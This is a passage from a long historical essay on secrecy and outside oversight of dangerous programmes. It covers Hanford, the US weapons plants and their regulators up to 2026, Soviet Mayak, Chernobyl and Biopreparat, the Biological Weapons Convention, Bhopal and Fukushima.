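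Nobody told the people living near Hanford about the Green Run. They found out in 1986, when the Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, released 19,000 pages of documents in response to requests from activists, and reporters noticed the odd name. By then it was clear that the Green Run accounted for a small part of Hanford's iodine releases. The site had released nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run.

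The Advisory Committee thought it unlikely that the Green Run alone had directly harmed members of the public, and the government paid no compensation specifically for it. Thousands of people who had lived downwind sued DuPont and General Electric over Hanford's emissions as a whole, in litigation that lasted from the early 1990s until 2015. A jury awarded two of the first plaintiffs to reach trial about $545,000 between them. The government had indemnified the contractors, so it also paid for their lawyers.

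Secrecy also ruined the government's credibility about the risk. A federally funded study of people exposed as children later found no link between their estimated iodine dose and thyroid disease. Many residents rejected the study, as the Advisory Committee had predicted they would whatever it found.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The officials had a serious defence. They first feared that Germany would build a bomb before they did, and after 1949 they faced a hostile Soviet Union that had one. Workers were going to handle plutonium in any case, and protecting them required a way to measure it in the body. The method developed from the injections is still used with small changes. Secrecy at Hanford also sometimes had a genuine security purpose. In 1948 the Defense Department objected to a pamphlet about the site's waste because the Soviets might copy the methods to hide their own plants.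 Figures on contamination in the Columbia River could also have helped a foreign analyst estimate how much plutonium Hanford made.

This is a good reason to hide production figures and intelligence methods, but it does not explain why researchers could not ask a patient for permission. They could have told the patient that the injection would not help, without naming the metal. They would probably have found volunteers, since members of the public wrote to the Commission offering to be subjects in radiation research.

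The Green Run is harder to judge. The Advisory Committee accepted that its purpose had to stay secret, but pointed out that a government can warn people of a risk without revealing why it is imposing it. The US government did this with many bomb tests, warning the public while keeping the weapon's design secret. The Committee could not say whether such a warning would have been safe in 1949, but it would certainly have been safe long before 1986.

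As for speed, the Commission's own safety panel had concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak while still producing plutonium. The Green Run seems to have been of little use. Fallout contaminated the instruments, and a 1952 Commission report on atomic intelligence mentioned the test only in a list of times staff had used a certain device.

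The treatment of uranium miners is the clearest case against the national security defence. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas, while government researchers studied their health. The hazard was already known, and the Advisory Committee concluded that ventilating the mines and warning the men would probably not have threatened national security.

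### Controls from outside, 1974 to 1992

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, kept the weapons plants and the job of promoting nuclear energy. The new commission could order reactors to shut down, and in 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Very little changed at the weapons plants, because the department still wrote the safety rules and judged whether its own contractors obeyed them.

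A court ruling created the first real exception to this arrangement. In 1983 the department disclosed that its Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge had lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of mercury, some of which had gone into a local creek. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, a small campaign group, sued. The department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from the federal law on hazardous waste. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984) a federal judge in Tennessee disagreed, and also held that the plant needed permits for what it discharged into water. The ruling allowed environmental officials to inspect chemical waste at weapons plants and require permits for it, though the department kept control of purely radioactive material.

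Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster had drawn attention to the Energy Department's ageing reactors. The Board has five seats for experts, employs technical staff and has access to the plants. It cannot fine anyone or order a plant to stop. Its main power is to issue formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. In 1994, for example, it recommended that the department stabilise the plutonium left in tanks and containers when production ended. The department accepted and drew up a schedule, then missed many of the deadlines. The Board's public advice led the department to start work on a neglected hazard, but the Board could not make it finish on time.

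On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where Rockwell International made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. They were investigating environmental crimes, and the waste law that the Tennessee judge had applied was central to their case. In 1986 an internal department memorandum had called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal", yet the department kept paying Rockwell to run them. Plutonium core production stopped later in 1989 and never resumed there. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

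A congressional subcommittee complained that Rockwell's criminal fine was less than the performance bonuses it had received over the same period. Prosecutors charged no individuals at the company or the Department of Energy, although members of the grand jury had wanted them to. The plant's neighbours also sued, and in 2016 Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the plant's earlier operator, agreed to pay them $375 million. The department covered that payment under its indemnity. Rockwell paid the criminal fine itself, so the prosecution cost it more than the much larger civil settlement did.

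Ohio tried to fine the department for pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, but in April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law and made the department agree timetables with the states for treating waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. A fine that one government pays to another is a fairly weak deterrent, since no official loses money. Enforceable deadlines probably matter more, because managers have to find the staff and budget to meet them.

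### Near-accidents with the weapons themselves

None of these controls covered nuclear weapons once the military had custody of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the record of that custody in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified files, Freedom of Information Act requests and interviews. He wanted to test Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in some systems against the Berkeley group's more hopeful findings, and he deliberately chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group. The air force command in charge of the bombers had money, discipline, constant training and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by mistake.

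The files recorded many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal to take off instead. Pilots who believed that war had begun headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer drove out and flashed his lights to stop them.

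Sagan's strongest example is a safety measure that created a new danger. The Air Force kept an armed B-52 bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base failed, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on one of these flights. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed with four hydrogen bombs on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with the base and the bomber at the same moment and concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

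He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Backups had created new ways to fail. The organisations also learned less than the Berkeley researchers would have expected, because the people who wrote up incidents had reasons to blame a junior operator, play the incident down or leave it out. The Air Force did stop flying these missions with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash, which scattered plutonium on Danish territory and could not be hidden.

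The Berkeley side can reasonably reply that something worked every time: the officer reached the runway, and the bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion. Near-accidents can't show how close other incidents came to disaster, and nobody can calculate a probability from them. But civilian leaders relied on a clean record without knowing about many of the incidents behind it, which is hard to defend under either theory.

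### The regulators since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to revive the nuclear industry, which he said regulation had "atrophied". One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules, and by March 2026 the agency was considering looser limits on radiation exposure, according to High Country News' *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026).

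In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), after Hanson spoke up for the agency's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* describes this as the first dismissal of a commissioner in the agency's history and reports that more than 400 staff had left since the president took office. At a meeting that summer, a Department of Energy lawyer told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." According to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), House Democrats worried about reports that an official on loan from the department had told the agency to "rubber stamp" certain reactor projects.

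The agency can still legally refuse a licence, and one lawyer's boast doesn't prove that it has approved anything unsafe. But its commissioners now know that they can lose their jobs for defending its independence.

Some commercial reactors no longer need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval in their experimental stage, because the Department of Energy is authorising them itself, including several outside its own laboratories. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had rewritten its safety orders for this purpose and shared them with the companies before making them public. The new orders were about a third as long as the old ones and raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an accident investigation. The department said that the changes would speed up innovation without jeopardising safety, and it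 published the orders in February 2026. Shorter rules aren't necessarily worse. The more basic problem is that the department was judging the reactors' safety while under presidential orders to get three of them running by 4 July 2026. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict before 1974, when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The Safety Board is in a worse position. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Board fell to two members in January 2025 and to one, Patricia Lee, that October. The Spokesman-Review warned that the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum of three. The seats were still empty the following summer.

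The Board's access to information has also shrunk. By law, the energy secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to plants, staff and records (Exchange Monitor, *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*). Lee (2026) told Congress in January 2026 that there had been delays but no formal refusals. In July she said that the department had explicitly denied eight requests. The Board could not see unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). According to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, the department tried to restrict access in a similar way in 2018, and Congress responded by limiting the secretary's power to refuse.

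In August 2026 the department also revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four more, under the name Project Velocity. It says it is replacing box-ticking with accountability for results. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors helped to write the changes, and objects that the changes end standardised injury reporting. That objection seems strong, because an overseer can't judge a contractor by its results if the contractor no longer has to report them in a comparable form.

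The Board can still publish its findings. In October 2026 radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed work box at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and burned for 45 minutes. According to the Board's account, reported in La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, the extinguisher failed and the workers had been handling far larger quantities than before. No one outside the site was hurt, and tests on the workers found no contamination. The Board lacked the quorum to issue a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary would have had to answer.

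## Records of the Soviet programmes: Mayak, Biopreparat and Chernobyl

The US Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of its own plants, but Congress, the courts and the press were independent of it. Over several decades they forced its successors to disclose secrets and obey some laws. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party chose the ministers who ran dangerous plants and the inspectors who checked them, as well as the judges and newspaper editors. An engineer or doctor who saw a danger could complain only to people who answered to the same leadership. Most of the evidence about the results came out after 1988, as that leadership was losing control.

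### Mayak

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals began making plutonium for the first Soviet bombs in 1948. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, ran the bomb project, and Mayak's workers lived in a closed city that did not appear on public maps. From 1953 the plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons under a deliberately uninformative name. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, workers received an average external dose of around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. That is about ten times today's usual limit for radiation workers.

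Between 1949 and 1956 the Mayak plant discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking and for watering their cattle. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* puts the total at over 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies, and dates some 98% of it to the two years from December 1949. About 28,000 people lived along the river. Officials surveyed the contamination in 1951, then closed off the banks, dug wells and moved some of the villages without telling residents why.

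A tank of highly radioactive waste exploded on 29 September 1957 after its cooling failed. The cloud contaminated a strip of land roughly 300 kilometres long, and officials moved more than 10,000 people out of it over about two years, again without a proper explanation. A third release followed in 1967, when wind blew radioactive dust from the dried-out bed of Lake Karachay, where the plant had also dumped waste.

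The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989, 32 years after it happened. Figures for the dumping in the Techa appeared only in the early 1990s, about four decades after the worst of it. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) write in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that Cold War tension hindered scientific exchange until then.

Some people abroad had known much earlier. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist* as if it were common knowledge. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet ecology journals and found studies of fish, plants and mammals in heavily contaminated areas that omitted the location and the cause of the contamination. He worked out the likely place and date from the species and the timing of the experiments. In 1977 the CIA released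 files under the Freedom of Information Act showing that its informants had reported a serious nuclear accident in the Urals years before.

Critics suspected the CIA of keeping quiet to spare the American nuclear industry, but it may have been protecting its sources. Either way, its knowledge did not help the villagers, because the agency had no obligation to them and they had no way to ask it for information.

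Russian taxpayers have paid for the benefits that victims began to receive in the 1990s. Prosecutors eventually charged a director of Mayak, Vitaly Sadovnikov, over waste that reached the Techa River between 2001 and 2004. His case ended in 2006 under an amnesty marking the centenary of Russia's parliament.

### Who stood trial for Chernobyl

The ministry that owned Mayak was also responsible for designing the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The RBMK was a scaled-up version of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl in the 1960s, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. The two ministries involved approved a gas-cooled design in 1968, then switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to get.

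In July 1987 a court in the town of Chernobyl convicted six men. Plant director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the fatal test, each got ten years in a labour camp. A shift chief got five years and the head of the reactor workshop got three. The sixth man, Yuri Laushkin, the state safety inspector at the plant, got two years. Foreign reporters could attend the opening and the verdict but not the evidence in between.

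Nobody from the reactor's design institutes or the ministries stood trial. The party leadership had dismissed several senior people in July 1986, including a deputy minister at Medium Machine Building, a deputy director of the design institute and the head of the nuclear regulator. Prosecutors set aside the reactor's design for a separate case, which never reached court. A trial of the designers would soon have implicated the ministers who had approved the reactor and the regulator that had licensed it, and therefore the party.

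### How the official account changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no right to investigate the Chernobyl accident. It depended on an offer from Moscow, which had "expressed its willingness" to provide information, the agency's director general told member states. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation presented its findings in Vienna. Its leader, Valery Legasov, was a senior figure at the Kurchatov Institute, which had directed the scientific work on the RBMK reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, his account stressed human error and became the basis of the IAEA's first report.

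That report, IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), is usually called INSAG-1, after the advisory group that wrote it with the Soviet experts. It attributed the accident mainly to an improbable series of violations by the operators. The group revised this view in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the institutions that had allowed it. The group admitted that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios".

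The main thing the IAEA group had not heard about in 1986 was a fault in the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of each rod, with a column of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. On the night of the accident, the operators had raised nearly all of them. Boiling in the cooling water was also increasing the reactor's power, which caused more boiling. Lowering the rods for the emergency shutdown probably set off the final power surge, although the IAEA group accepted that nobody may ever know for certain.

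Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct it but made no changes, and the restrictions he proposed on raising the rods never came into force. People in the industry apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, which is similar to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Other warnings included an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975 and a fuel failure at Chernobyl in 1982. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

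Several of the violations that had seemed so damning in 1986 also turned out to be nothing of the kind:

| Criticism of the operators in 1986 | What the IAEA group concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed at the time |
| They ran all eight main cooling pumps at once | No document forbade this, though the flow in several pumps was too high |
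| They switched off the emergency core cooling | The test plan required it and the chief engineer had approved it, though it stayed off far too long |
| They disabled the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They left too few control rods in the core | This was a violation, and more dangerous than anyone had said in 1986 |

The designers were partly responsible even for the last violation, because the instrument that calculated the margin of rods left in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

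The 1992 report also faults the operators. When they could not bring the reactor up to the power the test required, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping, which the IAEA group thought was the most reprehensible thing they did. Dyatlov thought the group still blamed the operators for too much. In Nuclear Engineering International, he complained that the group had repeated a technical error he had pointed out to the agency's director general in 1987.

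Much of the new evidence came from a commission the Soviet regulator set up in 1990 under Nikolai Shteynberg. Its report found that by early June 1986 the government's own commission already had documents describing some of the reactor's defects and its breaches of Soviet safety standards. None of this went into the papers for Vienna nearly three months later. Afterwards the Kurchatov Institute itself concluded that the effect of the graphite was the only explanation consistent with the data. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, so he may have sympathised with its operators, just as Legasov had reasons to protect the designers. But his commission had evidence from documents and from the reactors themselves. It noted that engineers had altered every remaining RBMK after the accident, which made little sense if the staff were the whole problem. Psychologists had also compared Chernobyl's staff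 with those at other nuclear plants and found them no better or worse.

Foreign engineers were only partly misled in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reports that Moscow had already admitted some design faults. British engineers had rejected this type of reactor, the RBMK, in a 1977 assessment, and Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity company, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that "the designer failed". The British engineers had been free to recommend against the RBMK because their government wasn't committed to it. The Soviet regulator had approved the design even though it broke many Soviet rules.

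After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet authorities replaced the control rods, cut the time needed to insert them from 18 to 12 seconds, put extra absorbers in the core and added a faster shutdown system. Scientists had known about the problem with the rods for three years, but could not get them changed until an explosion released radiation that could be measured across Europe. Even then, the IAEA group had to rely on the Soviet authorities' own account of most of the repairs.

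### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but according to Infection Control Today, the Soviet programme continued and expanded in secret for decades. The Soviet leadership created Biopreparat in about 1973, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that ran research institutes and factories for vaccines and other medical products. Some of that work was real, which made the cover convincing. But most of its senior managers were military officers, and a directorate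 of the defence ministry gave it orders and money. Staff with low clearances were told that their work was defensive, and the few who knew otherwise could not discuss it with colleagues. Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), its deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. The military also ran its own separate laboratories.

The treaty may have helped the programme to grow. Soviet officials assumed, or said they assumed, that the Americans were cheating too, and no inspector could show them otherwise. The treaty also gave them a strong reason to hide the work from anyone in their own government who might have objected to its cost or danger.

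### Reconstructing the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. A military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, stood in the south of the city. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors could have saved more lives if they had known. Officials warned residents about contaminated meat and burned uninspected meat at roadblocks.

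When the United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to The Moscow Times, Soviet and Russian officials kept to that explanation, or blamed other natural causes, for ten years. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the tainted-meat explanation in detail in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking to visit the city, was among the American scientists who heard them. The scientists found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. Like the IAEA's advisers two years earlier, they had only the evidence that Soviet officials had chosen to present.

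Meselson finally got a team into the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team pieced together the patients' histories from other sources. They had a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes of local pathologists, who had kept records of 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

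The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

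The release could be dated because five men who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. A diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday, from early morning until evening. It blew that way in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Tainted meat would not explain why the victims had been downwind of a laboratory on a particular day. The autopsies also showed that they had breathed the disease in.

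Soviet officials had reported roughly the right number of deaths but lied about the cause. Some things remain unexplained, such as why no patient was younger than 24. The team did no interviews inside Compound 19 and could not say what work was going on there or what had gone wrong.

Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He worked for Biopreparat, not at Compound 19, so this account is second-hand, and specialists have questioned some of his other claims. His account of how Biopreparat was run is much stronger evidence, because he helped to run it.

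Vladimir Pasechnik, an earlier defector, had made more difference. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had thought and that most of it was hidden in apparently civilian institutes, and he gave them names and places to ask about. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 he let British and American experts into four sites. Alibek later described how his staff had prepared the buildings and rehearsed their answers, but the visitors still saw equipment that did not fit the explanations they were given.

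Boris Yeltsin was party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In 1992, as president of Russia, he said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the anthrax outbreak there, and the state compensated the victims' families. But the official he had put in charge of biological disarmament soon cast doubt on the military explanation, and no court has tried anyone for the release or the cover-up.

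### What inspectors could see

The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites while Biopreparat was still at work. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also return to any listed site, and the hosts had to get them there within nine hours of being told which one. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

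Outsiders could count the missiles and see them cut up or blown up, but under the biological convention they could see only what a government chose to show them.

Inspections like those under the INF Treaty might not have uncovered Biopreparat. Missiles are large, have no civilian use and leave the factory by rail or road, whereas a biological weapons plant can share most of its equipment with a vaccine plant and can be cleaned before inspectors arrive. INF inspectors could also visit only the listed sites. Their inspection rights expired in 2001, and when the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

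Visits to biological sites can still be useful, because experts who know the work can ask questions that test a false story. In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to open civilian biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. British and American experts visited several Russian plants in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on equal access, and its experts visited Western sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The companies worried about their trade secrets, and some Western officials thought Russia was using the visits to claim that everyone was equally suspect. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, Russia would not open its own, and the visits stopped after 1994. Under the agreement, outsiders never entered the military laboratories, including Compound 19, which were under the strongest suspicion.

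Wider talks on a binding protocol, with declarations and visits for every member of the convention, ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. Supporters replied that some checking was better than none, and that having to prepare for visitors would increase a cheat's risk of discovery. The Soviet record supports both sides in part. Biopreparat's staff deceived visitors with only partial success, but a defector had already told the visitors where to look.

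### The biological convention in 2026

The convention still has no formal means of verification. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026), and compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block the result. It failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 (Guthrie, 2025) and continued its work into 2026.

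Delegates had formally agreed about 90% of the draft by the second day of the Working Group's August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the points still in dispute include how much should depend on consensus in future. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

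The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports the most progress in negotiations on a body to advise governments about new science. Delegates are also negotiating a body to help members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with the peaceful uses of biology. Both could be useful, but neither would give an inspector the right to enter a suspect laboratory. The negotiating group meets once more, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of all the members in 2027.

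## Public inquiries into industrial disasters: Bhopal, Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX

Soviet officials could usually decide what outside investigators saw. When a private company in a democracy causes a disaster, investigators can often question its managers and read their emails, and courts can order it to pay. The record is therefore much fuller on who made the dangerous decisions, what the overseer knew and who could have intervened. Bhopal, Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the two 737 MAX crashes led to years of litigation, but no executive has served a prison sentence for any of them.

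### Bhopal, 1984

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. The reaction heated the tank until about 40 tonnes of the poison escaped as gas over the crowded neighbourhoods outside, killing thousands of people. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration months earlier, a scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower that should have burned it off. Some think the water came from workers washing out pipes. Union Carbide, the factory's American parent company, says a disgruntled worker let it in on purpose, but sabotage would not explain why all three safety systems were out of use.

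The Bhopal factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the company, and Indian investors, including publicly owned institutions, held the rest. Indian managers ran the plant, but the parent company had supplied the basic design, and in 1982 its inspectors had warned that a serious toxic release was possible. Either company could have stored less methyl isocyanate or stopped work until the safety systems were running again.

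The state government of Madhya Pradesh could also have acted. It had about 15 inspectors for more than 8,000 factories, and the two in Bhopal were mechanical engineers with little knowledge of chemical hazards. But officials knew the plant had problems, because a leak had killed a worker in 1981 and a local journalist had written about the danger. In 1982 the state's labour minister assured the assembly that the factory posed no threat to the city.

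Bhopal was the deadliest of the four disasters, but it never had a full public inquiry and has the least detailed official account of who decided what. The state appointed a judge to hold an inquiry, then ended it a year later before he had reported. Government scientists published a technical study, but much of the evidence about management comes from journalists and lawsuits.

The first dispute in the Bhopal lawsuits was over whether American or Indian courts should hear them. In 1985 India's parliament gave the central government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government sued in New York. It argued that Indian courts could not handle the case, while Union Carbide argued that they could. Judge John Keenan sided with the company in 1986, partly because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The company agreed to accept the authority of the Indian courts. The government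 then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion and settled for $470 million in February 1989.

*Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), a Supreme Court of India judgment that reviews the whole dispute, shows why the Indian government accepted so much less. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had assets in India worth only about 1 billion rupees, or 13% of the settlement. To collect more, the government would have had to ask American courts to enforce an Indian judgment against the parent company. Union Carbide could then have objected that Indian law was unfair to it, since India's rule of absolute liability allowed a hazardous business fewer defences than American law did.

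The Indian court had justified the settlement by the victims' urgent need for relief. But challenges to the deal held up the money until October 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. The settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but officials eventually recognised 5,295 deaths and almost 528,000 minor injuries. Interest and a rising dollar enlarged the fund, and the government paid out more than 30 billion rupees. That still averaged only about 50,000 rupees per victim, although the families of the dead received more.

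When the court upheld the settlement in 1991, it ordered the Indian government to cover any shortfall and to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance. It also opposed victims' attempts to reopen the settlement, but changed its mind in 2010 and petitioned for more than $1 billion. The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* notes that the petition also named Dow Chemical, which had bought Union Carbide in 2001. In March 2023 the Supreme Court of India rejected the petition and called the failure to buy the insurance "gross negligence". Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* maintains that the Indian court had no jurisdiction over Dow and that the ruling ended the matter.

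The Indian government seems to have been a poor representative for the victims, who could not replace it. It had licensed the factory, public institutions owned some of the shares in the company that ran it, and the government failed to carry out its part of the settlement.

The settlement ended the criminal cases too, but the 1991 ruling revived them. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the charge against the Indian managers from culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison, to causing death by negligence, which carried up to two. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former managers, including the subsidiary's chairman, Keshub Mahindra. It sentenced each to two years and a fine of about $2,000, then released them on bail while they appealed. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*, the Supreme Court later refused to reopen the case, which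 would have allowed prosecutors to seek harsher sentences. Warren Anderson, the parent company's chairman, had left India on bail within days of the disaster. The United States refused to extradite him, and he died in 2014.

Bhopal led both India and the United States to pass new laws in 1986. India's environmental protection act let the central government close dangerous plants, and the American law made factories tell local people which hazardous chemicals they stored and released. But 337 tonnes of toxic waste remained at the factory site until January 2025, when contractors removed it at public expense.

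### Fukushima, 2011

A government research body warned in 2002 that a great earthquake could raise a tsunami anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric (Tepco) applied this assessment to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and calculated that waves could exceed 15 metres. The plant's defences were designed for waves of about 6 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, asked a panel of outside engineers to study the method further, and Tepco built no new defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about the calculated height flooded the plant, cut off almost all its power and caused three reactors to melt down.

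The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, could have ordered Tepco to act, but it was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament set up a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It found that both the agency and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could black out the plant, but that the agency never ordered Tepco to prepare for one. In the 1990s a separate safety body had asked the power companies to draft its reasons for not requiring plants to prepare for a long blackout.

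The commission called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to oversee, and described the accident as "profoundly manmade". In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as deference to authority. Critics reasonably objected that blaming culture made it harder to hold particular people responsible.

Several inquiries examined the Fukushima accident, including a parliamentary commission (the first of its kind in Japan's history), a government committee and an independent one (International House of Japan, 2026). The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived, while the government committee found no good evidence of this. Having several inquiries was useful because readers of the parliamentary report alone might have taken its suspicion for an established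 fact.

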